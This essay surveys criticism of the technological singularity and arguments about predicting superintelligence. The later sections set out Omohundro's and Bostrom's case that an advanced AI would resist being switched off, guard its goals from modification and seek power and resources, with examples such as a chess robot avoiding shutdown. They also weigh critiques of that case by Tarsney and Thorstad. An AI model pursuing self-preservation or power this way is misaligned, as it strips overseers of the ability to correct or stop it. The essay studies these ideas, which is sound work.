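Suppose that in 1999 a city was considering a sea wall that would take 20 years to build and would then protect it for a century. A mayor who ignored everything after 2035 would count only 16 years of protection and might well refuse to pay. But nobody can be sure whether the city will still need the wall after 2035. If there is an even chance that it will, the expected protection is 16 years plus half of the other 84, or 58 years. The mayor's mistake is to treat an unknown benefit as zero, which people can do without having heard of Vinge.

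Brand offered no evidence that the idea causes the haste. People whose products become obsolete within a year have reason to plan only months ahead, with or without the idea. But a remark Vinge made in 2007 fits Brand's worry. He told an audience that had come to hear about long-term thinking that it is impractical in a future with a singularity.

Bruce Sterling, who made his "plot coupons" complaint in the same period, spoke in the Long Now Foundation's seminar series in June 2004. According to its summary, he called the singularity "an end-of-history notion" that was "showing its age". He said that 2005 was close and the world was still intelligible. Computer networks had accelerated wildly, he said, but water networks had not, and the world was running short of water. He mocked believers who thought a smooth line on a graph showed that they would soon be superhuman, and who therefore saw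 no need to motivate voters, raise money or persuade the press.

Brand thought the idea made people reckless, while Sterling thought it made them passive. Both could be right about different people, but if so, believing the idea does not by itself determine how someone behaves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who were among those who took it most seriously, were neither reckless nor passive, and responded by spending years on what goals a superintelligence would have.

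Sterling described what would follow a singularity, although he granted that it was "formally unthinkable". He thought the people living then would not feel that they were "post" anything and would find most things banal. He expected several singularities on different schedules, and thought the whole process would be messy and people would still die. He also considered how a society might slow a dangerous technology down, by giving prizes for restraint or by letting commerce destroy the prestige of science. If the technology destroyed a few cities, the survivors might accept a world government with intense surveillance. The idea he was criticising had prompted these long-term thoughts. He admitted as much when he said that in science fiction it was better to be "fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate".

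In a later comment quoted by Edge, Sterling said more bluntly, "It's just not happening." He saw no business model for a singularity and no powerful group that wanted one. This now looks mistaken, since the leaders of the largest AI companies use the word for what they expect their products to cause.

The best reply to Brand and Sterling is that an unpredictable outcome can make early action more urgent. In Transpolitica's survey, Wood takes up Maxwell's picture of a traveller on a watershed, where a step too small to notice determines which of two valleys he goes down into. Nobody can predict which, but a traveller who cares should choose his steps before he starts down. Brand would probably have agreed, since he ended his chapter by hoping that humanity would dodge the singularity and proposed to "warn about it early and begin to build in correctives". Warning people means describing what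 might happen, so his proposal requires some speculation.

### Whether it draws concern away from the present

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, made the most careful version of the complaint. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) is mainly about technologies to enhance human beings, and Kurzweil appears only in the notes. Nordmann described how a single sentence can start with a possible development and drop the "if" before it ends with a consequence that demands attention now.

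Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing. He accepts that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. He rejects the shortened version, in which anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already complicit in murder. The conditional statement does not support the shortened one until somebody shows that the treatment is likely to exist, and people leave out that step.

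Graphs of past progress make the slide easier. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell words by concentrating. Patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006. According to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 at "a similar rate of progress".

At eight bits to a letter, a person who speaks 150 five-letter words a minute produces about 6,000 bits a minute. If "a similar rate" means that patients gain the same number of bits each year, they gain 9.5 a year and reach 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about four words. If it means that their speed grows twentyfold every four years, they overtake speech in about 2013, so neither reading has them matching speech in 2020. Almost any growth curve can fit two measurements, and the workshop seems to have based its date more on the general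 idea of rapid growth than on the data.

Nordmann drew three objections from cases like this. The first is that foresight that relies on sleight of hand does not deserve to be taken seriously. This is plainly right wherever the sleight of hand occurs. The second is that ethical concern is "a scarce resource", which people should not waste on incredible futures while real developments need their attention. He contrasted this with global warming, where the public first asked whether the trend was real and then how to slow it down, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

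The usual answer to the second objection is that people sensibly prepare for unlikely disasters if they are bad enough. Most homeowners insure against a fire that they will never have. This answer needs a limit, because otherwise anyone could demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Nordmann was therefore right to ask for evidence that the possibility is real, but he asked for too much when he criticised Bostrom. Bostrom had written that people should consider the possibility of machines reaching human-level intelligence by 2050, because assuming they will not is a big assumption that could turn out to be false. Nordmann read this as an inference from uncertainty to equal odds, but a chance of one in ten would be enough to support Bostrom's conclusion.

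Nordmann's list of distractions shows how hard it is to tell in advance which ideas deserve attention. It includes molecular manufacturing within 20 to 50 years, machines that invade people's privacy by reading their minds, and changes to criminal law to deal with machines that act with increasing independence. Molecular manufacturing still looks remote in 2026, but software that acts with considerable independence is in ordinary use, so someone who spent 2007 thinking about who is responsible for its actions was early but not wasting time.

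There is also weak evidence against the claim that concern about the remote future crowds out concern about the present. Fast and Horvitz found that the share of AI articles expressing a fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. The shares expressing worries about jobs and ethics also rose sharply in recent years, which is not what one would expect if fear of losing control were displacing them. The evidence is weak because it comes from one newspaper and does not measure how legislators or philosophers spend their time.

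Nordmann's third objection is that anyone who asks whether a future with radically changed people would be good needs a standard to judge it by, and each candidate has problems. The idea of a fixed human nature is historically implausible. Present-day values may be irrelevant to the people of that future, and imposing them would be paternalistic. The only alternative is to make no judgement. He thought people should ask instead why they should accept a particular technological promise now. This is a strong objection to detailed verdicts on how superhuman beings ought to live, but it does not apply to the simplest concerns. Engineers who bury nuclear waste do not know what people will value in ten thousand years, but they can safely assume that those people will not want the waste in their drinking water.

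A year later, in *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) attacked the singularity by name and accused its believers of abducting "the moral imagination into a speculative no-man's-land". He denied that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mostly seen computers improve.

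Readers of the magazine objected that his comparison depended on which inventions he chose to count. One, who signed himself TomC, had shared Nordmann's impression until he tried to write a list and it grew very long, from pacemakers and container shipping to the mobile phone. TomC also made the more important point that a history of acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity, which depends on whether somebody can build an AI that improves itself. The example of Nordmann's grandmother is therefore good evidence against Kurzweil, who relies on trends, but has little bearing on Good's argument, which would work even in a century of slow progress if somebody eventually built the first such machine.

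Armin Grunwald, another German philosopher of technology, later agreed with Nordmann that reflecting on speculative technologies is not applied ethics. But he thought it had a place as "explorative philosophy", provided that writers make clear what kind of knowledge they are offering. Doing so would keep their claims explicitly conditional.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did not think anyone was doing wrong by studying the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) he gave five reasons for doing other work himself:

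- There were much easier questions that nobody could answer yet, and researchers would probably have to answer them first.
- The further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal.
- There was "relatively little worth saying" about the singularity, given how little anyone knew, and other people were already saying it well.
- The Doomsday Argument made him doubt that billions of glorious years lay ahead. It treats each person as a random draw from everybody who will ever live. Somebody drawn at random would be unlikely to come near the beginning of a very long history, so people have some reason to think that history will be short.
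- His limited experience of AI research suggested that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away.

The third reason, an argument from comparative advantage, is the best. It allows for "a few people devoting their lives" to the subject, just as a few should worry about asteroids. The first reason applies to someone who wants to build a human-level AI, but less to someone who wants to prepare in case someone else does. The fourth seems to support the opposite conclusion, because if humanity's history may be short, it is worth asking what might end it.

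Yudkowsky answered the fifth point in the comments. He wrote that Aaronson was confusing his own ignorance of how to build an AI with positive knowledge that it was far away. Atomic energy and heavier-than-air flight, he argued, had looked fifty years off or impossible both a hundred years and five years before they were achieved. The 18 years since have supported Yudkowsky's warning much more than Aaronson's guess.

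Aaronson based his "relatively little worth saying" on people's ignorance in 2008, which could lessen, so it differs from the argument from definition despite sounding like it. He rejected the idea that future AIs would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. Like Sullivan in the 1998 debate, he relied on the theory of computation. By this reasoning, a person could understand a mind that thought ten thousand times faster, but only in "extreme slow motion", taking about 27 years to follow each day of its thought.

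### The comparison with religion

In the 2010 io9 article *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*, Annalee Newitz rejected belief in the singularity for the same reason as belief in Heaven. Newitz had met an enthusiast who claimed that eating potato chips after the singularity would be ecstatic because people's senses would be so much sharper. Newitz compared this to the Heaven taught in Sunday school, with a better version of everything people already like, and thought it showed no understanding of how technology changes a society.

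Newitz's counterexample was penicillin, which cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, but bacteria then evolved resistance to it. Pamphlets similarly promised that industrial machinery would bring an age of leisure, but when Friedrich Engels walked through Manchester in the 1840s, the pollution and the state of the workers shocked him. Newitz went too far in writing that penicillin left people "just as vulnerable" as before, since far fewer people now die of infections. But the general lesson is sound, and even Doctorow, who defended the fiction, called the criticism of the forecasts "spot on" in Boing Boing's *The Singularity won't be heaven* (2010). Newitz concluded that a story in which today's problems disappear and no new ones arise is probably a fantasy, while one with complications and "many possible outcomes" is getting closer to the truth.

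Shermer wrote that he becomes suspicious whenever a prophet announces that the biggest event in history will come within the prophet's own lifetime. He wanted to hear someone predict it for the year 7510, but saw that such a prediction would offer nobody any hope. His criticism is easy to apply to Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045. Aaronson mentions that Kurzweil takes hundreds of supplements a day to improve his chances of living to see the singularity.

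Shermer thought that AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence, because biologists had mapped the whole nervous system of a roundworm and still had no idea how it "thinks". This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that depend on copying the brain, as Kurzweil's partly do, but it does not count against other ways of building AI. The general-purpose systems of 2026 were built without a complete understanding of any nervous system.

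Erik Sofge made the longest case in 2014, in *The End Is A.I* for Popular Science. He calls belief in the singularity "a secular, SF-based belief system" and compares Vinge, who cited a short story in his essay, to a prophet quoting scripture. He also observes that science fiction writers tend to skip over how a machine becomes conscious. In Vinge's *True Names* (1981), the first self-aware computer system grows from a security program that the government had abandoned, and Vinge explains this in a few paragraphs near the end. In *The Terminator*, the military system just "got smart". Readers who often see this may come to think that a machine left running will become intelligent on its own.

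Sofge's other evidence was a list of missed deadlines. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1970 that human-level AI would arrive in three to eight years. This record is good reason to distrust the dates AI researchers give, but little reason to think the event will never happen, since a computer did eventually beat the chess champion.

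Sofge also wrote that the singularity's "most urgent feature" was its "near-term certainty". That is a fairer description of Kurzweil's view, but it is unfair to Vinge, who in 1993 described the circumstances in which the singularity would not happen.

The novelist Ramez Naam had told Sofge that researchers were only building better specialised systems and were not moving towards general AI "in anyway". Today's general-purpose models show that he was wrong about the direction of the field. His criticism of the word "singularity" has held up better. In Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, he complained that people treat the singularity as the answer to everything, including their worries about their health, climate change and poverty. He blamed the grandeur of the term, which he thought encouraged "magical reasoning".

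In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) responded to journalists and friends who kept asking him whether the singularity was just a religious apocalypse, a "Rapture of the Nerds". He described another route to it, in which tiny networked sensors and processors spread through every object until the whole environment is in some sense intelligent. If that resembles a religion, he said, it resembles animism, the belief that things have spirits, rather than an apocalypse. The most extreme virtual realities would resemble yet another kind of religion. Vinge said there were "religious analogies in all directions" because technology had begun to touch the deepest questions about the mind.

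This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the resemblance settles the matter. If every version of the future looks like some religion, people can't use the resemblance to work out which versions are false. An ancient hope can also be achievable. People told stories about flying for thousands of years before anybody built an aeroplane.

But Vinge did not address the more useful part of the criticism, which is about the believers. People who badly want something to be true tend to check the evidence for it less carefully, which is a reason to trust an enthusiast's confidence less and look at the argument instead. The same reasoning applies equally to people who would hate the singularity to be real. It does not apply to forecasts of extinction, since few of the people who make them can be hoping to be right.

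### Three complaints that people often run together

Freddie deBoer makes three complaints about the idea of runaway AI within a few paragraphs of *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*. He says that it has been "popularized to death", that it rests on extrapolation and hypothetical scenarios instead of evidence, and that nobody can define it well enough to test it ("That which is not definable cannot be falsifiable").

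Most of the critics make only the first two complaints. Nordmann and Newitz object to bad arguments, and Newitz clearly thinks that better ones are available. A more recent example is Adam Becker, who in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil's "quiet confidence" in forecasts that seem outrageous, and Kurzweil's claim that an exponential trend makes the singularity inevitable. A trend can't do that by itself, since it may stop. But a critic who points this out is saying that Kurzweil claims to know too much, not that there is nothing to know. One of the forecasts Becker quotes is that AI will match every human ability by 2029. This can turn out false, so deBoer's objection about testing does not apply to it.

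No named author seems to have said outright that speculation about the singularity is uninteresting because of how people define it. Some anonymous sources come close. TV Tropes calls predictions about the singularity impossible by definition, but still lists the guesses that fiction has made. A joke mocks futurists for defining the singularity as the point beyond which nobody can know anything and then writing about it at length. The joke is a fair criticism of anyone who holds the strict definition, though such a person could answer it by giving up the definition and continuing to speculate.

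George Dvorsky, Naam's opponent in the 2014 debate, proposed to retire the word because "it describes what we don't know rather than what we do know", but he wanted more specific terms to replace it because he thought the future was slowly becoming clearer. Horner makes the strongest statement in *Googling the Future*, which takes Kurzweil's book as its main example. Horner argues that forecasting is "conceptually and logically flawed" and that better methods and evidence would not fix it. This objection applies to all forecasting, including the serious kind, and does not depend on what "singularity" means.

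Even a proof that nothing informative can be said about the world after superintelligence would not show that people have written too much about it. A very small amount of writing would not be too much, so the critic would still need the figures that nobody has collected. Much of the writing is also about whether a singularity will happen, when, and what might lead to it, which the proof would not cover. And people may have other reasons to read about the aftermath. *About the "Singularity"* (Kenyon Review, 2013) argues that asking whether Kurzweil's idea is accurate misunderstands the nature of prophecy. It says that nobody in 1914 could have predicted the next hundred years, but that the prophecies of science fiction truly represent what their creators and admirers think about human beings. If that is right, a book can teach its readers something even if it is worthless as a forecast.

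The writing could still be well argued. Someone could reason without a mistake from assumptions about superintelligence that nobody can check, just as a proof that every ball in a fair lottery has the same chance can be faultless and still not help a gambler. The workshop's forecast about brain implants, by contrast, was badly argued, but it was about a quantity that engineers could measure, so anyone who waited until 2020 could find out whether it was true.

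## Predicting what a smarter mind achieves without predicting how, 2005 to 2019

Most of Kurzweil's critics thought he claimed to know too much about the future. Anyone who believed that the world after the singularity was unpredictable would have had to say the same about his whole book, and he answered them in the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that physicists have learned a good deal about black holes by reasoning, though nobody has ever been inside one, and that people could gain "meaningful insights" into the world after the singularity in the same way. He acknowledged the difficulty, estimating that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ calculations per second and that civilisation in 2099 would perform 10⁶⁰.

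A year later the writer Kevin Kelly criticised Kurzweil's use of exponential curves. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that such curves are smooth, and said that by "singularity" he meant something like an event horizon, not a point of infinity. He called seeing past it "difficult rather than impossible". Physicists expect black holes to give off a faint glow called Hawking radiation, which he thought might carry coded information about the inside.

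The radiation does not help Kurzweil's case. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, its temperature would be less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, and astronomers have never detected it. We also receive no signal from the years after a singularity. His point about reasoning is better, but physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole because they have a theory that they have tested outside, and the theory does not change at the horizon. A futurist would similarly need a principle that applies to minds on both sides of the singularity, with evidence for it from this side. Kurzweil used physics as one such principle to estimate that the whole universe could support at most about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. That limits what later minds could do but does not help predict what they would choose to do.

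### Three schools and their strong claims

By 2007 Yudkowsky, who had defended incomprehensibility in 1998, was looking for a principle of this kind. In a short post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), an AI safety research group, he divided writers on the singularity into three schools and identified a core claim and a strong claim for each.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
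|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect as much change as they have already seen expect too little. | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. |
| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Once technology improves on them, the future will differ in kind from the past. | To know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be as smart as it is, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
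| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can build better technology for making minds smarter. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges far beyond the human level before it reaches physical limits. |

The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky thought the strong claims tended to conflict. Someone who extends the historical growth of computing to the year 2099 is predicting what superhuman minds will have built by then, which the event-horizon school says nobody can do. They are also assuming that these minds will keep to the pace of human engineers, which the intelligence-explosion school denies. Yudkowsky spelled out only these two conflicts, but the event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools also conflict with each other, because the latter predicts that superhuman minds will rapidly improve themselves up to the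 limits of physics.

The event-horizon school's strong claim contains an inference that its core claim does not need. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level. The school concludes from this that the entire future would be unpredictable, although the example concerns only the choice of a move. (Yudkowsky listed Vinge as the school's only advocate, which was a little unfair, since in 1998 Vinge had defended something much closer to the core claim.)

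In the same post, Yudkowsky complained that an old FAQ for Extropians had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, and he asked what made that time interesting apart from the definition. A thesis, he wrote, needs "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition." This is a good test, and the argument from definition fails it because it has no premise about superintelligence from which to conclude that prediction would fail.

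### The better player's moves and the result

Chess also provides the best answer to the event-horizon school. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe that Kasparov plays better than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". His own chess was too weak to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either man's next move, he would pick the best one he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. But he expected their game to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov wins, and a win for Mr. G would count against his belief.

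He also gave a more ordinary example. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and every turn were different.

Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the rating system gives the stronger player an expected score of

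E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With an advantage of 800 points this is 1/(1 + 10^(−2)), or about 0.99. Uncertainty can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Ignoring draws, so that E is simply the chance of winning, the uncertainty about the winner is −E log₂E − (1 − E) log₂(1 − E).

| Rating advantage | Expected score | Uncertainty about the winner (bits) |
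|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

Suppose a spectator knows the players' ratings but cannot tell a good move from a bad one. If the stronger player has 30 legal moves and the spectator thinks them all equally likely, his uncertainty about the next move is log₂30, or about 4.9 bits, some sixty times his uncertainty about who will win. Over forty such moves there are about 10⁵⁹ possible sequences, all equally likely to him. A spectator who knew more chess could rule out many of the moves, so his uncertainty would be lower, but in most positions he would still be much less sure of the move than of the winner.

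The table also shows that a larger gap in ability makes the result easier to predict, contrary to what the event-horizon school suggests.

Someone can know the result without knowing any of the moves that produce it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns in a chess game, you write down how likely you think each move is. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You have exactly the same expectations about each machine's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, you have probably missed something, and your position is worse than you believed. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

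Your belief about the result therefore includes knowledge that your probabilities for the moves leave out, which is that Deep Blue chooses its moves because they lead to winning. With unlimited computing power, you could work out where every move led and would not need this knowledge. People have limited computing power, so they often need it.

### What the inference needs

Yudkowsky specified that he had to know his friend wanted him to catch the flight, was a good enough planner, and knew the city well enough. In general, a forecaster needs to know the agent's goal and its ability relative to the task. A passenger in a stranger's car can't predict where he will end up, however well the stranger drives, because he doesn't know where the stranger wants to go.

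Both pieces of knowledge are easy to get in chess, where the rules fix the goal and past games determine the players' ratings. Nobody has a record of contests between people and a superintelligence, although by definition it would have a large advantage in most of them. The superintelligence's goal is harder to know, but people could know it if the builders managed to install the one they intended, as Bostrom also assumed in his 1998 prediction from values.

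Greater ability also has to matter to the result. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares three games. Almost everyone learns to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so even a much smarter opponent can do no better than draw. Chess leaves a lot of room to play better than humans do. Pinball represents tasks so hard that no intelligent being could do them well. If politics or the economy is more like pinball than chess, a superintelligence might often fail to get what it wants, and knowing its goal would be much less useful for predicting the outcome. The forecast is also weak when equals compete, as the full bit of uncertainty in the first row of the table shows. If several superintelligences of similar ability wanted incompatible things, people could know all their goals and still have no idea which would prevail.

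The most serious limitation is that a goal covers only part of what people care about. Outside games like chess, where only the result matters, how a result is achieved often matters more than the result itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given everyone alive tumours because that is the fastest way to run the trials. A prediction that the system would find a cure would have been correct but of little use, because it would have left out the harm done in finding it.

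### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

It may be possible to predict some of a superintelligence's intermediate goals without knowing its final goals. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he illustrated the argument for self-protection with a chess robot. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, and being switched off means playing no chess, it should try to avoid being switched off.

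Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of positions that the program searches. More computing power would let it search more positions, but would never lead it to consider the plug in the wall. This is correct about Deep Blue, but it does not apply to a system that can represent the plug and act on it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines a perfect tic-tac-toe player that can use its own transistors as a radio, reach the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. Predicting what a machine might do therefore requires knowing what else it can perceive and do, even if the game it plays is simple.

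*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gave the idea its standard form. It begins with what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Nobody can therefore assume that a very intelligent mind would also be kind or curious, but Bostrom thought its behavior could still be predicted in three ways. If the designers are competent, the agent will pursue the goal they gave it. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. And even if its final goal is unknown, it will probably pursue subgoals that are useful for almost any final goal. He called this last idea the instrumental convergence thesis.

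The main subgoals he listed were survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He argued that these subgoals become more useful for predicting an agent's behavior as it becomes more intelligent, because it is more likely to notice what would help it.

Bostrom argued that a very wide range of goals, including modest ones, would lead a superintelligence without rivals to expand through space, as he had predicted in 1998. Even if it cared only about its home planet, he wrote, it could use resources from elsewhere to calculate better ways of running the planet and to build stronger defences around it. If it only wanted to make 32 paperclips, it could make them and then go on checking that there were really 32. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but it would keep checking if it had resources to spare and nothing better to do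 with them.

Bostrom listed exceptions to most of his subgoals. For example, an agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. The need for intelligence can also fall over time, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom also warned that an agent might pursue a predictable subgoal by a method nobody had thought of.

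### How much the subgoals predict

In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that an AI of a generic design could develop these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. They thought the weak claim was nearly certain but that the strong one depended on hidden assumptions. Humans are intelligent and have many different goals, yet plenty turn down powerful careers or make no effort to become more rational. The Puritan minister John Cotton warned that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan.

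A reader replied that giving up something useful in order to enjoy something else is not a counterexample. Spending money on a trip to Tahiti, for example, does not show that money is useless. This answers the examples of people who sacrifice some of their intelligence for pleasure. It does not answer Cotton, because whether a subgoal seems useful depends partly on what the agent believes, and Cotton thought that more learning would make people worse at what mattered most.

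Armstrong and his co-authors also questioned whether an AI that has goals would pursue them with perfect consistency. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro imagined a machine that must play both chess and checkers and decide how much each is worth. He expected such a system to give every outcome a number, its utility, and to choose whatever has the highest expected utility. An agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. If it prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, a trader can charge it a penny for each swap until it has the fruit it started with and less money. But Armstrong and his co-authors noted that people buy useless extended warranties without losing all their money to such tricks. An AI that loses equally little has only a weak reason to reorganise its whole mind, unless it faces ruthless competitors.

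Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The third is that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The first claim does not establish the second. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The second claim is also far weaker than the third.

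This criticism of the inference is sound, but it leaves open whether an AI's other values would be strong enough to restrain it. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This shows that a machine need not take instructions as literally as the one in Russell's example does, but an answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how a powerful agent would act.

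Others have tried to measure how much one can predict about an agent whose goals are unknown. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires. Tarsney (2025) reports in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that Gallow found some convergent subgoals but did not think seeking power was one of them. Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that it is. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that every assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it.

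Suppose, for example, that such an agent must choose between two doors. It can have outcome A, B or C behind the first, but only A behind the second. No ranking of the outcomes makes the second door better, and two-thirds of them make it worse, so an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals can bet on the first. If the first door instead offers A or B and the second offers C or D, half of all rankings favour each door, and the observer can only guess.

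Tarsney proves that in many situations no suitable measure of power ranks all the agent's options, so "agents seek power" doesn't predict its choice. He argues that the idea is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Such an agent is more like the one at the first pair of doors, because complete control would let it have whatever the alternatives offered. The prediction therefore works best for the agents people have most reason to fear, provided they behave like the agent in the model.

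### A detailed forecast from economics

Bostrom's second way of predicting a superintelligence, from the motives it inherits, applies to digital minds copied from human brains. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson described a civilisation of these brain emulations, or "ems", each copied from a particular person. He had published an early version of the idea in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994. In the book, he assumed that ems would arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, then used standard economics and other established sciences to work out how they would live.

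Much of the book depends on an argument about wages. Suppose an em that can do a lawyer's work costs a dollar an hour to run. As long as lawyers earn more than that, someone can profit by running another copy, so the copying continues until the wage falls to about a dollar. The human workforce cannot grow this quickly because people take about twenty years to raise and train. Hanson inferred that most ems would earn little more than they needed to exist, work most of the time, and be copies of a small number of unusually productive people. Ordinary humans would have to live on their investments.

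Hanson also expected the economy to double every month or so, which would make it about 4,000 times larger within a year. A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a human, so the era might last only a year or two by the calendar while its inhabitants experienced thousands of years. Hanson wrote several hundred pages about this world, although some of Vinge's followers had told him not to analyse it. He said much less about what would come afterwards, which lay beyond his own prediction horizon.

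The general-purpose AI systems of 2026 are not copies of anybody's brain, so the book's starting assumption now looks unlikely to come true. Its argument about wages could still apply to them, because it requires only that machines can do human work and that copies are cheap. But Hanson's conclusions about ems' friendships and love affairs depend on ems having human motives. Bostrom warned that even with real emulations, copying a brain or enhancing it later could easily corrupt its values.

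Economics is also difficult to apply to creatures that can copy themselves. The wage falls only if nobody effectively limits the copying. A government could tax copies heavily, or all the copies of one talented lawyer could agree not to work for less than ten dollars. Hanson could answer that regions without such limits would grow faster and become dominant, but that adds a prediction about politics. Errors also accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. If a conclusion depends on ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35 per cent.

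Hanson's book shows that creating greater-than-human intelligence need not end detailed forecasting, since a civilisation of ems could outthink ours and would still, on his assumptions, have rents and wages. The book does not refute the strongest version of the unpredictability claim, because ems are only weakly superhuman.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The strongest formal argument on the other side is Yampolskiy's proof that the exact actions of a superintelligence are unpredictable, even to people who know its final goals. It has five steps:

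1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. So nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

Like the argument from definition, the proof relies on a definition, but a much more reasonable one. It defines superintelligence by its ability, then tries to show that predicting it would require the same ability.

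Step 3 is true only if the person can predict all the decisions that show the machine's superior intelligence. A beginner can predict a chess grandmaster's move when the grandmaster is in check and has only one legal move. People can also predict many things that a cleverer colleague will do, such as taking the lift to the tenth floor, because these decisions don't require the colleague's cleverness. The proof therefore shows that a person would predict some of the superintelligence's decisions wrongly, but not that every decision would surprise them.

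The person must also work without help and finish in time. Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its moves by running an identical machine. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* pointed out that somebody could do Deep Blue's calculations by hand, though at one position per second a single move could take over a thousand years. The article states the principle more carefully than Yampolskiy does, limiting it to tasks too complicated for perfect play and to people who have no machine to help them.

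With these conditions the proof is convincing, but exact actions can also be hard to predict for reasons other than superior intelligence. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that it is sometimes impossible to predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and even if the agent never chooses at random. This limit would apply even between equally intelligent agents. For example, if a child has decided to do the opposite of whatever you announce, any prediction you tell her will be wrong, but one you write down and hide can still be right.

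Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. People can still prove things about many individual programs. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that the only way to find out what some complex processes will do is to run them. But Yampolskiy also reports Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that some processes of this kind become predictable if one ignores the small details and asks only about large-scale behaviour.

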